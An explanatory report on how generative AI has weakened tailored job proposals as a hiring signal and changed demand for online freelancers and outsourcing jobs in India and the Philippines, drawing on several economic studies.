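Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American insurer advertises for someone to build a tool that flags duplicate claims. The job is worth $100, after costs, to whoever wins it. A letter tailored to the job raises an applicant's chance of winning from 2% to 10%, so sending one is worth $8. A strong programmer in Hanoi sees at once what the insurer needs and writes the letter in ten minutes, which takes $3 of her time. A weak programmer in Texas would need an hour, worth $15, to work out the problem, so he sends a standard letter. The insurer can therefore take a tailored letter as a sign of a strong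 programmer, even if it doesn't care about the letter itself.

With AI, strong and weak applicants can both produce a tailored letter for a few cents, and both do. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and finish such jobs 90% of the time, while the other half finish them 50% of the time. An applicant who sent a tailored letter used to have a 90% chance of finishing the job, but now has a 70% chance, the average for all applicants. If the programmer in Hanoi asks for $150 and the Texan asks for $130, the insurer no longer has a reason to pay the extra $20. She is even less likely to be hired if he has reviews and she has none, or if the insurer feels safer hiring an American.

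### What clients paid for a tailored proposal

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured this change on Freelancer.com, a global marketplace where more workers come from India than from any other country. They studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In April 2023, the marketplace added a tool that writes a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile with one click.

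To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five questions covered tailoring, including whether the applicant understood the goal or offered a plan. The other four covered skills, experience, English and tone. The tailoring questions counted double, and a proposal copied almost entirely from another by the same worker scored zero on them. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

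They then worked out how large a price cut would help an applicant as much as a better proposal or a better reputation.

| Improvement of one standard deviation (a typical difference between applicants) | Worth before ChatGPT | Worth from late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Reputation score | $27.96 | $46.24 |

Good English alone was not worth much even before ChatGPT, when an improvement of one standard deviation was worth about $27 on the tailoring questions but only about $7 on the other four questions.

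The proposals had been informative because they showed effort, even though applicants took only a minute and a half on average to read the job and reply. When the same worker spent longer, the proposal scored higher, and workers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Proposals written with the marketplace's AI tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, against 5.2 before ChatGPT, and the ones that took longer scored lower. Applicants who took more time still did better work, but clients could no longer identify them by their proposals.

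The rise in applications may explain some of the shift towards reputation. The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Galdin said in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that around 60 can arrive within a few minutes. A client who can't read them all may start at the top of the list, which the marketplace ranks mostly by reputation. Galdin and Silbert tried to allow for this by counting only applications that the client had probably looked at. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) also found that clients on Freelancer.com came to rely less on cover letters and more on applicants' past work on the site.

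### A market without written signals

These figures don't show whether clients ended up with worse workers. To estimate this, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT. They inferred applicants' abilities and costs from the effort they put into their proposals and the prices they asked. They then simulated the same market without proposals, so clients had to choose by price, reputation, country and how soon an applicant responded.

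| Group of applicants | Change in how often clients hire them |
|---|---|
| Most able fifth | −19% |
| Least able fifth | +14% |
| No previous jobs on the site | −6.7% |
| Low reputation | −7.5% |
| Middle reputation | −2.6% |
| High reputation | +2.2% |
| Six rich English-speaking countries | +4.5% |
| Rest of Europe | +0.3% |
| South Asia | −2.5% |
| All other countries | −3.1% |

The most able workers lose partly because they tend to have higher costs, so they can't win on price. Clients can't identify them from their profiles either, since reputation, country and response time together explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. The average winning bid falls by 5%. Clients are about as well off as before because they pay less for weaker work, while workers as a group are about 4% worse off.

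On these estimates, the loss of written signals makes hiring worse but moves comparatively little work between countries. Most of the changes in who gets hired happen within regions. For example, a client who would have hired an excellent programmer in India hires a mediocre one there instead.

Still, the changes favour rich English-speaking countries. Before ChatGPT, clients treated a South Asian applicant's bid roughly as if it were $49 higher than the same bid from an English-speaking country. This could be prejudice, or it could reflect something about the work that proposals didn't reveal, and the model can't separate the two. Applicants with that disadvantage need an unusually good proposal to win, so they have more to lose when proposals stop influencing hiring. But this can't be the whole explanation, because clients slightly preferred applicants from "all other countries", which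 include the Philippines and Vietnam, to those from the English-speaking group, yet hired fewer of them in the simulation.

The 19% is probably close to the most that AI could do in this way. The simulation assumes proposals are worthless, whereas clients in 2024 still put some value on them. It also gives clients no new way to test applicants and leaves out any effect of AI on the work itself. Cui and colleagues found no evidence of a change in pay or the overall number of matches. Clients could still be choosing less able people, because even in the simulation the share of jobs that lead to a hire falls by only 1.5%.

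### An experiment in which writing help worked

An earlier experiment points the other way. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, tested writing help on 480,948 people who joined a large online labour market in June and July 2021. Half of them, chosen at random, got software that underlined mistakes in their profile, which serves as a résumé, and suggested corrections, but couldn't write the profile for them. Horton and Wiles consulted for the marketplace.

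About 195,000 of these people completed a profile and got the marketplace's approval. Within a month, clients had hired 3.09% of those without the software and 3.34% of those with it, an increase of 8%. The software didn't lead people to apply for more jobs or ask for more money. Among those who found hourly work, average pay was 10% higher with the software, apparently because clients chose different workers.

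Wiles and colleagues found no sign that clients were disappointed by the extra people they hired, as they should have been if good writing had been a valuable signal of ability. Clients' private ratings averaged 8.63 out of 10 for workers without the software and 8.56 for workers with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clients rehired about 8% of workers in each group.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because clients would have hired most of the rated workers even without the software. If 8 in every 108 hires happened only because of the software, those extra workers would need an average rating of about 7.6, a full point below the others, to pull the group's average down to 8.56. This estimate is very uncertain. Wiles and colleagues calculate that the extra hires are unlikely to have been as much as 2.4 points worse, but a smaller drop in quality could have gone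 unnoticed.

They attribute their result to clearer writing. A programmer who writes "I have make payment system for three bank" has the experience a bank wants, but a hurried client may miss it because of the grammar. Correcting the sentence makes that experience easier to see without adding any new facts.

### Help for some and help for everyone

The difference between the tools helps reconcile the two studies. The 2021 software corrected grammar, which is a poor guide to whether someone can program. The later tools wrote the part of the proposal that showed the applicant had read and understood the job, and that part had been a good guide to ability. Clients can find able people more easily when bad grammar no longer counts against applicants, but less easily when every applicant has a convincing plan.

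The advantage of writing help also depends on how many applicants get it. In the experiment, half the newcomers got the software, and they competed with the other half and with established workers. Some of the extra jobs they won may have come at other applicants' expense, but Wiles and colleagues could not measure this. If every applicant's writing improves equally, nobody gains an advantage. The researchers expected more capable tools to "ruin" writing as a signal of ability.

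*Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, by Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), shows that AI can make it either easier or harder to choose between applicants. If AI improves strong applicants' pitches more than weak applicants', it widens the gap between them and makes choosing easier. If it helps weak applicants more, the pitches become harder to tell apart.

In a 2023 experiment, 343 people wrote job applications or start-up pitches, both in a field they knew and in one they didn't. They wrote each one without ChatGPT, then could use ChatGPT to improve it. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing guessed which writers were experts. Their errors were 4% to 9% larger, depending on the measure, when the writer had used ChatGPT, even though they were told when it had been used.

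For writers from non-English-speaking countries, such as Mexico and Poland, ChatGPT improved experts' pitches more than non-experts', and by one measure it made the guesses more accurate. By another measure, the effect was not clearly different from that in English-speaking countries. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that, unlike non-experts, experts with limited English still know their field's English terms and can steer the chatbot. Today's models need less steering than the ChatGPT of 2023, so the experts' advantage may have shrunk.

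Better writing may also fail to help the applicant. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments with cover letters, in which AI improved weaker applicants' letters the most but didn't win them more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters.

### A capable newcomer with no reviews

AI helps a capable programmer in Hanoi or Lahore who has no reviews yet if clumsy English was holding her back, because clients will read her application more fairly. If she already wrote careful, specific proposals, she loses the one thing that set her apart. In both cases, clients now give more weight to the reviews she lacks.

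Being foreign also seems to count against newcomers more than against established workers. Galdin and Silbert estimate that, among applicants who opened a job between 5 and 45 minutes after it appeared, a South Asian newcomer was about $70 behind a newcomer from an English-speaking country, leaving aside price and ability. Among those with a high reputation, the South Asian was about $16 ahead. The pattern was similar for those who responded sooner. For most of those who responded later, the South Asian stayed behind, but by much less once both had a high reputation. A good record can apparently do a lot to overcome clients' doubts about a worker's country, but newcomers need a first job to start one.

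Without the grammar software, newcomers in the main English-speaking countries were about twice as likely to find work as newcomers elsewhere, and the software didn't close this gap. It made people outside those countries 8.4% more likely to be hired and people in them 7.4% more likely, a difference that could be due to chance.

Applicants can try to get a first job by offering to work for very little. More than a quarter of the applicants in Galdin and Silbert's model bid as if they would pay to get the job, probably because a good first review would help them win later ones. This favours people who can afford to lose money for a while, and they aren't necessarily the best programmers.

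### What can replace the letter

Clients do want better evidence. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, evaluators were willing to pay 6% to 9% more for a background check or market research when a pitch had involved ChatGPT. In a follow-up survey, recruiters most often preferred interviews. Interviews are harder to fake than letters, but they favour fluent English speakers, so they can bring back the language barrier that AI had removed from the writing.

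Ratings are quick to read but don't distinguish well between workers. In the résumé experiment, workers' average public scores for skills, quality and other measures were all above 4.75 out of 5. AI can also answer a written test taken at home, just as it can write an application letter.

Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial hires, in which the client pays for a small piece of the real work. Applicants can use AI in the trial without misleading the client, provided they will also use it on the job, because the client wants to know how good the finished work will be. The drawback is the cost, which matters more for small jobs. Paying three applicants $20 each adds 40% to the price of a $150 job, while three trials at $500 each would add only 2.5% to a contract worth $60,000 a year.

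An agency can spread the cost of testing a worker over many small jobs. An outsourcing firm in Manila can test a programmer once, place her with twenty clients and vouch for her while she has no reputation of her own. In return, she gives up part of her pay. If application letters keep losing their value, capable newcomers may have more reason to join such a firm than to compete alone on a marketplace.

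## Has online freelance work shifted between countries or disappeared?

If clients learn less from application letters than they used to, they may hire different freelancers. AI also affects how many jobs are available. Freelance marketplaces record who is hired and how many jobs there are, so economists have used these records to look for early signs of work moving between countries or disappearing.

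Most of the trade on online freelance sites is already offshoring. *Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2026) studies a marketplace where 91% of transactions cross a border, with most clients in the United States, Australia and Britain and most workers in developing countries. Each contract lists the skills it requires, so researchers can track proofreading separately from Photoshop work. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer* notes that freelancers often finish several projects a month, so a change in demand shows up quickly, whereas an insurer with a five-year contract in Manila would take much longer to react.

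But these features also make the sites unrepresentative. A client can stop buying logos without dismissing anyone. Jobs usually come with a written brief and a finished product to hand over, which makes them easy to give to a stranger or a chatbot. The sites also account for very little of what firms buy. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) reports that they took just 0.66% of spending in late 2021 among a group of companies that all used them regularly. Many people on the sites work only occasionally. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) tracks 49,610 Upwork freelancers who had won at least one contract in 2022. Between 2021 and early 2026, they won no contracts in more than half of the quarters.

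### Translators and web developers in 2023

*AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023), one of the earliest studies, compared translators on a global marketplace with freelancers in construction design, whose work ChatGPT could hardly affect. It paired translators with designers who had similar experience, prices and ratings, which left 2,276 people, and compared the six months from May 2022 with the first ten months of 2023. Relative to the designers, translators took on 9.0% fewer translation jobs and earned 29.7% less from them. In a separate comparison with designers, web developers won 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more from them.

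The 29.7% fall in earnings may mostly reflect translators who found no work in a given month, and the total paid for translation could have fallen by more or less than 30%. Translators in the full data had no translation job in about four out of five months. Qiao and colleagues kept these empty months and worked with the logarithm of earnings. Since zero has no logarithm, that usually means adding $1 to every figure first. On this scale, a translator who goes from one $280 job in a month to none drops by 5.6. If six translators in every hundred did so and nothing changed for the rest, the average would fall by 0.34, which is close to the estimated fall of 0.353 behind the 29.7%.

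Translators' losses did not depend on where they lived, so these results show no sign of the work moving to lower-wage countries. Among web developers, Americans gained more than people elsewhere, the opposite of what offshoring would produce. Qiao and colleagues suggest that location affects how easily a freelancer can use ChatGPT.

They also proposed that every occupation has a turning point. Until AI reaches it, each improvement helps freelancers work faster and earn more, but after that, each improvement takes work away. They tested this on eleven more kinds of work and a second event, the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Some occupations gained both times, some lost both times, and some gained and then lost, but none lost and then gained. The web developers' earlier gains are therefore a poor guide to the present, now that AI agents write production software.

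Displaced freelancers can also move into other fields and increase competition there. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, used job posts and bids from another large marketplace up to August 2023. In the kinds of work that ChatGPT did best, the number of jobs fell by more than the number of people competing for them, so each job drew more bids. Competition grew most in programming, which paid more than other work (an average of $345 per job, against $239) and which ChatGPT had made easier for people from other fields to enter. A programmer in Hanoi might then bid against former copywriters as well as other programmers.

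### Non-native speakers in a falling market

Jingman Cao and Zhonglin Li (2025), economists at the National University of Singapore, ran the most direct test of whether AI helps people with weaker English. They compared native and non-native English speakers on Upwork in the eleven months before and after ChatGPT's release. Wong (2025) reports in *Levelling the playing field* that the market was shrinking and non-native speakers lost less. Non-native speakers did 1.5% better than native speakers in number of jobs, 4% better in earnings per job and 5.5% better in total earnings.

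Cao and Li then ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in November 2021, and found that non-native speakers were already catching up.

| Gain relative to native speakers | After ChatGPT | Placebo, a year earlier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 points |
| Earnings per job | 4.0% | 2.2% | 1.8 points |
| Total earnings | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.3 points |

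If non-native speakers would have kept catching up at the earlier pace without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT could explain only the gains in the last column, which are less than half of the gain in total earnings and almost none of the gain in jobs. Cao and Li warn that their main estimates may overstate the effect of AI. Wong takes the placebo as confirmation that ChatGPT was a "powerful accelerator", but that description fits only the earnings results at best.

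The comparison group is another problem. Cao and Li assumed that ChatGPT's help with language would do little for native speakers, which is reasonable, but clients could still replace them with ChatGPT. If a copywriter in Ohio loses a client this way, non-native speakers look better off by comparison, even though the client didn't hire one of them instead.

Some of the other results do suggest that the language barrier fell. Non-native speakers moved into contracts with bigger budgets and longer deadlines. Those who were already fluent also formed more connections with clients in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, even though they needed translation least. AI may have helped them by polishing English that was already good, as it did for the support agents in the Philippines. Technical fields such as engineering saw clearer gains than administrative support and customer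 service, where client feedback was mixed.

A freelancer's first language is also only a rough guide to where they live. A Polish programmer in Chicago counts as a non-native speaker, so work that moves from native to non-native speakers doesn't necessarily leave the country.

### A third fewer contracts for developing countries

Betai and Chen, economists at George Washington University, studied differences between countries directly and presented their results in slides at a conference in January 2026. Their data cover more than 2,700 skills on a marketplace with workers in over 100 countries, from January 2022 to December 2024.

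Betai and Chen estimated which skills AI could replace by asking a GPT model to rate, from 0 to 1, how well AI could do the tasks each skill requires with minimal human input. They asked 100 times per skill and averaged the ratings. Writing, software engineering and English translation scored above 0.9, while firefighting and fashion modelling scored below 0.25. They then used difference-in-differences to test whether contracts for high-scoring skills fell more than those for low-scoring skills after ChatGPT came out.

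For workers in developing countries, the number of contracts at the average score fell by 34% and their total value by 43%. The numbers of clients and active workers each fell by about a third.

One slide gives the fall in value as 53%. This appears to be a slip over logarithms. The estimate for value is −0.820 for a score of 1, and the slide uses an average score of 0.65. Multiplying the two gives −0.53, a change measured in log points, which are close to percentages only when they are small. The actual percentage change is:

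e^(−0.53) − 1 = −41%

With a slightly higher average score of 0.69, the same calculation gives falls of 43% in value and 34% in contracts. These match the other slides, so 43% is the better figure for the fall in value.

Both figures, however, compare a skill of average exposure with an imaginary skill that AI could not do at all, so they are not simple counts of lost work. If contracts for that imaginary skill had grown by 20%, a 34% relative fall would mean an actual fall of 21%. Comparing skills that exist is safer. Betai and Chen estimate that contracts for a skill scoring 0.9 fell by about 26% relative to one scoring 0.4.

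Something other than AI could also have reduced demand for the high-scoring skills. Software and web development are near the top of the list, and technology companies were cutting costs in late 2022 for reasons that had little to do with ChatGPT. But a slump in the technology industry would not explain a decline in proofreading.

Most of the lost writing and design work probably left the marketplace rather than moving to developed countries. If clients had moved it from freelancers in Dhaka to freelancers in Ohio, contracts in those skills should have risen in developed countries compared with other skills, but Betai and Chen found no effect for workers there.

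### Gaining share while losing income

Cao and Li's results show how one group of freelancers did relative to another, which determines each group's share of the market. Betai and Chen's results come closer to measuring the total amount of work, at least for the skills that AI can do. A group can gain market share and still lose work if the total shrinks.

In a hypothetical marketplace, native speakers earn $40 million a year and non-native speakers earn $60 million. After clients start using AI, native speakers keep 70% of their earnings. Non-native speakers keep a share 5.5% larger than that, or about 74% (0.70 × 1.055).

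| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers | Total | Non-native share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $40.0 million | $60.0 million | $100.0 million | 60.0% |
| After | $28.0 million | $44.3 million | $72.3 million | 61.3% |

Non-native speakers now have a larger share of the market, but their total income has fallen by $15.7 million. A 5.5% gain relative to native speakers would raise their income only if native speakers' earnings fell by less than 5.2%. If AI accounts for just 2.3 points of that gain, it could offset a fall of up to 2.2%.

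AI can thus make foreign freelancers more competitive while also making them poorer. In terms of Baldwin's forecast, it can make workers in different countries better substitutes for each other without causing a wave of offshoring, because clients have less work to send to any of them.

The two studies still partly conflict, even after accounting for the difference between share and total. If freelancers in rich countries lost nothing while those in poor countries lost a third of their contracts, the share of poor countries must have fallen, and non-native speakers probably lost share too. However, Betai and Chen's method compares skills with each other in the same week, so it cannot detect a decline that affects all skills equally. If American freelancers had lost 20% of their work in every skill, the estimated effect for them would be zero. The lack of a measured effect in rich countries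 is therefore weak evidence that freelancers there kept their work.

The studies also group workers differently. Cao and Li count a German translator as a non-native speaker, while Betai and Chen count the same translator as a developed-country worker. Cao and Li's data end in October 2023, when clients were still finding out what ChatGPT could do. Betai and Chen's data end fourteen months later.

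### Cheaper tasks and dearer contracts

Siddiq and Zhang's Upwork data are the most current, running to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand for freelancers in translation, the most exposed category, fell by 7.0% relative to a category with no exposure. The gap was 9.6% in the last four quarters, so the decline was still getting worse more than three years after the release.

These numbers look mild next to Betai and Chen's, but Siddiq and Zhang measured demand in a way that shrinks large changes. They added one to each freelancer's number of contracts before taking logarithms, so a freelancer who goes from one contract to none shows up as a fall of 50% instead of 100%. They also studied only people whose profiles were still on the site in March 2026, which leaves out, for example, a translator who closed her account in 2024.

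Price has come to matter more. In the last four quarters, the gap in demand between more expensive and cheaper freelancers narrowed by 7.9% more in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one. Education, work history and reputation counted for less. This could help workers in poorer countries, who tend to charge less. However, Siddiq and Zhang did not report results by country, and a beginner in Ohio may also charge low rates. They also had only the rates freelancers were asking in March 2026, so anyone who had cut their rate to stay in work would be counted as cheaper for the whole period, although Siddiq and Zhang found that rates change little over time.

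Prices may be falling for the same task as well. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, and thirteen of these also thought it was replacing freelancers. One said that freelancers once had an informal rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but that prices had since fallen to between $1 and $3. He blamed newcomers who underbid, and then design templates and AI. Another said that clients offered her less because they could "do this with AI, too". This threat was enough to lower the offer, whether or not they could. The interviews show how prices can fall, but they can't establish how common this is, because Hasan recruited mostly students through his own networks and only three people spoke of pressure on prices.

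Betai and Chen found that the average contract became more valuable. This can be consistent with the story of the one-dollar logo, because an average can rise when the cheapest jobs disappear. Suppose a freelancer in Dhaka used to sell ten logos at $5 each and one website for $200, an average of about $23 per contract. Now she sells two logos at $3 each and one website for $180. All her prices have fallen and her income is down by about a quarter, but her average contract is worth $62.

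Freelancers who stayed in business on the marketplace Betai and Chen studied each won 37% fewer jobs but were paid 41% more per job. Together, these changes would lower their income by about 11%, but the net change was not statistically significant. The estimate also excludes freelancers who stopped getting work.

In the exposed skills, the top 1% of freelancers increased their share of jobs and earnings by 17 to 20 percentage points. This seems to conflict with an earlier study, *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024), which found that a strong record did not protect freelancers and that the best of them may have suffered most.

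Both results are possible if the top 1% are different people after ChatGPT. The top 1% can also gain share without getting any more work. Suppose the best-paid of 100 freelancers earns $1,250 and the other 99 earn $3,750 in total. If the others' total falls to $1,600 and the top earner's income stays the same, the market shrinks by 43% and the top earner's share rises from 25% to 44%.

### What clients did instead

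A contract may disappear from a marketplace because the client used AI instead, but the client may also have given the job to an employee, hired the freelancer directly or dropped the project.

Stevens, who works for the expense-management company Ramp, could see what some of Ramp's customers bought instead. He followed companies that had used freelance marketplaces in each of the first two quarters of 2022. The marketplaces' share of these companies' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic's share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the companies that had bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none three years later.

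Some of the companies that stopped buying from freelance marketplaces would have stopped anyway. A company that hired someone to build its website in 2022 may not need another in 2025, and the companies were chosen because they were buying at the start, so some were bound to drop out. Spending on the marketplaces did not begin its lasting decline until the third quarter of 2024, so part of the earlier fall in their share of total spending came from growth in other spending.

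Stevens therefore compared companies that had relied heavily on freelancers with those that had used them little. The heaviest users cut back most on freelancers and increased their AI spending most. For each dollar they cut from freelance marketplaces, they spent about three cents more on AI, compared with 30 cents in the next group. This is good evidence that some clients replaced freelancers with software, but the figures overstate the savings because they leave out the pay of employees who now write the prompts and check the results.

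Freelance marketplaces report fewer buyers and larger jobs. Fiverr, which built its business on small, cheap tasks, lost 700,000 active buyers in the year to mid-2026, about a fifth of the total, according to CFi.CN's *Fiverr二季营收下滑10% AI冲击加速业务转型* (2026). Its chief executive blamed AI for the decline in simple writing and translation. Projects worth more than $1,000 were still growing in programming, technology and design. In July the company lowered its forecast for the year and shifted further towards complex projects, according to Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026).

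Upwork has held up better. Upwork (2026) told investors that clients bought $914 million of work through it in the third quarter of 2026, about 11% below the average quarter of 2023, before allowing for inflation. Spending per client and per contract both reached records, but as with the freelancer in Dhaka, that could be because small jobs have gone. Work that requires AI skills did grow, by 55% in a year to $112 million, or about 12% of the total. Some of it probably resembles the work one of Hasan's interviewees described, where clients build 60% or 70% of a program with AI, get stuck, and need a fairly senior developer to finish it.

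Upwork also attributes its difficulty finding clients to people increasingly asking AI assistants for recommendations instead of using search engines, which used to bring many clients to the site. Clients lost this way may still hire someone abroad without using Upwork.

The marketplaces' records also leave out longer-term jobs. Upwork announced the purchase of WorkMotion, which acts as the legal employer of its clients' staff in other countries. If an American firm finds a developer in Lahore on a marketplace and later employs her through a company like this, contract data show one fewer freelancer, although the job is still in Pakistan.

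## What has happened to outsourcing jobs in India and the Philippines?

Most offshore office work is done under long contracts that never appear on a freelance marketplace, and India and the Philippines do much of it. India's IT and business process industry had 5.4 million jobs in 2023, according to the World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025). The Philippine industry had about 1.9 million in 2025. These industries should shrink if AI mainly automates office work, because answering routine questions, processing payrolls and writing simple code are among the things it does best. They should grow if AI mainly makes foreign workers easier to hire.

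The Philippine outsourcing industry has kept growing so far, but more slowly than before. In India, exports have risen while hiring has weakened. Neither trend is enough to show how AI has affected outsourcing jobs, because those jobs also depend on several other factors.

### Why growth alone can't decide it

Suppose an American insurer has 60 call-centre agents in Ohio and 40 in Manila. The table uses invented numbers to show three things that might happen next.

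| | Ohio | Manila | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| AI does a fifth of the work, and some of the rest moves abroad | 28 | 52 | 80 |
| AI does a fifth of the work, and nothing moves | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| AI has no effect, but the insurer loses a fifth of its customers | 48 | 32 | 80 |

In the second row, employment in Manila rises by 30% even though AI has removed a fifth of all the jobs. The last two rows are identical, so a fall in Manila wouldn't prove that AI had caused it.

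Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is helping the outsourcing industry grow. In *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers*, Rogelberg reports Slok's argument that companies buy more customer service when it gets cheaper. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal.

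Cheaper service creates jobs only if demand rises by more than productivity. In the study of support agents by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, an AI assistant let agents solve 15% more problems an hour. If a supplier passed on the whole saving, the price per problem would fall by about 13%, and clients would have to buy 15% more help just to keep the same number of agents busy. A company might buy more help if it had been sending some customers to a web page to save money, but it has less reason to if its customers already get all the help they need, such as password resets.

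Slok's evidence is that Philippine call-centre employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million. But most of that period came before ChatGPT. Employment grew by an average of almost 8% a year over the whole period, but by only about half that in 2025.

He also points out that unemployment fell between 2021 and July 2026, from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines and from around 7% to 6% in India. National unemployment is a poor measure of job losses in outsourcing. It was high in 2021 because of the pandemic, and the outsourcing industry employs only about 4% of Philippine workers. If the industry dismissed a tenth of its staff and none of them found other work, the national rate would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points. The effect would be even smaller in India, where the industry employs around 1% of workers.

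Low wages may also protect these jobs for a while, since software can be not worth buying when foreign labour is cheap. Rogelberg gives monthly pay of about $243 to $1,948 for Philippine call-centre workers, compared with an American average of about $2,866. Automation could therefore replace the American job first, and the Philippine industry could look healthy until the software became much cheaper.

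### The Philippines: more revenue and slower hiring

The Philippine outsourcing industry earned $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), an opinion piece by the economist JC Punongbayan. Call centres and related services added roughly 60,000 workers, bringing their total to 1.68 million. Punongbayan described the industry as still expanding in November 2026, but these figures are for 2025, and there are only forecasts for 2026.

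The growth rates below come from *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026), an article in the outsourcing trade press. The last column is derived from the other two.

| | Revenue | Jobs | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | +9.2% | +8.2% | +0.9% |
| 2025 | +5.0% | +4.4% | +0.6% |
| 2026 (forecast) | +5.3% | +3.6% | +1.6% |

Punongbayan puts job growth in 2025 at 3.7%, while Ammachchi puts it at 4.4%. An extra 60,000 workers in call centres and related services is also a rise of 3.7%, so Punongbayan's figure may cover only that part of the industry and Ammachchi's the whole industry.

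Revenue is growing faster than employment, as Ammachchi says, but the gap is small. It was narrower in 2025 than in 2023, when few call centres could have been using generative AI on a large scale. Prices in the United States, the industry's main market, rose by almost 3% in 2025, so revenue per worker fell after inflation. AI could still have had a large effect if suppliers passed their savings on to clients. The number of calls and claims each worker handles would be a better measure of that effect than revenue per worker.

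Ammachchi attributes the gap partly to automation and partly to a change in how clients pay. Suppose an agent costs the client $12 an hour and settles three questions an hour, or $4 each. With AI, the agent settles four an hour, so 12 questions take three hours instead of four. A client who pays by the hour then pays $36 instead of $48, which reduces the supplier's revenue, while a client who pays $4 a question still pays $48. As more clients switch to paying for results, suppliers can maintain their revenue with fewer people.

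In 2022 the industry's association aimed for 2.5 million workers and $59 billion of revenue by 2028, but in July 2026 it cut the employment forecast to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million. The bottom of that range is below the 2025 level. Reaching the top would require growth of about 4% a year, close to the recent rate, while the old target would have required 9.6%. The Straits Times piece therefore treats the downgrade partly as a correction of an ambitious target. Proposed American measures against foreign call centres could also lead clients to delay expansion, regardless of AI's effects.

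Employment totals may also be slow to show job losses. Philippine law lets employers suspend workers without pay for up to six months without dismissing them, a practice the industry calls "floating status". According to Ammachchi, the American outsourcing company TTEC allegedly did this to at least 1,500 call-centre workers. Former employees said the telecoms company Verizon had ended its contract with TTEC, which could have happened for many reasons besides AI. Even several cases of this size would barely change a total of 1.9 million, and other firms are expanding. Concentrix expects to create 4,000 jobs at a new site in Quezon City, and Omega Healthcare has talked of doubling its Philippine staff to 5,000.

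New graduates could be finding it harder to get outsourcing jobs even while total employment grows. A call centre with 1,000 staff might lose 300 in a normal year and hire 340, growing by 40. If workers become nervous about the job market and only 200 leave, it can grow by the same 40 while hiring just 240. The industry's totals would look the same, but 100 fewer newcomers would have found work. Punongbayan suggests watching entry-level openings for this reason, though his warning signs come from American payroll data, not Philippine data.

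### India's largest IT firms

Hiring has been weaker at India's big IT firms, which write and maintain software for foreign companies. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest, added more than 100,000 employees in the year to March 2022, when the pandemic had raised demand for digital services. In the year to March 2024, after that boom had ended, TCS shrank by about 13,000 people, Infosys by 26,000 and Wipro by more than 24,000. TCS and Infosys each added only about 6,000 the following year.

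AI can't explain most of that first decline. AI tools in 2023 helped programmers but could not complete a project on their own, and clients were already cutting their technology budgets as interest rates rose. The firms had also hired far more people than they turned out to need.

In July 2025 TCS announced that it would cut about 2% of its workforce, roughly 12,000 people, mostly in middle and senior positions. Its headcount then fell by almost 20,000 in three months, to about 593,000. The chief executive, K. Krithivasan, blamed mismatched skills and difficulty placing some staff on projects, and denied that productivity gains from AI were the reason. An outsourcing firm has some motive to play down such gains, since clients would want a share of them, but also to talk them up, since it sells AI services.

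A firm can employ fewer beginners without dismissing anyone, by recruiting fewer graduates. This would appear in its job adverts rather than in a layoff announcement, so cutting managers doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that AI mainly threatens beginners.

TCS's headcount also leaves out the multinationals' own offices in India, known as global capability centres. The Indian industry association Nasscom and the consultancy Zinnov counted more than 1,700 of these centres, with about 1.9 million employees, in the year to March 2024. If an American bank takes a project away from TCS and gives it to 500 programmers in its own Bangalore office, TCS has less work but the bank is offshoring as much as before. Part of a decline at the outsourcing firms can therefore be work moving to these centres.

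### Fewer openings for call-centre agents and programmers

Job adverts give a broader view than a few large employers do. For its October 2025 study, the World Bank used 28 million online job listings from six South Asian countries between 2020 and 2025, mostly for white-collar work in Indian cities. It scored each occupation for AI exposure and for "complementarity", meaning how far people are likely to remain essential because the job involves personal contact, responsibility or expert judgement. Call-centre agents and software developers have high exposure and low complementarity, while lawyers and teachers score high on both.

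The World Bank then used difference-in-differences to compare more and less exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Group | Estimated change in listings, relative to less exposed jobs |
|---|---|
| Most exposed jobs with the least complementarity | about −20% |
| Call-centre agents, compared with machine operators | −24% |
| Exposed jobs that require only secondary education | −24% |
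| Entry-level jobs as exposed as software development, compared with those as exposed as an electrician's | −21% |
| Exposed jobs with high complementarity | no decline |
| Exposed senior jobs | no change |

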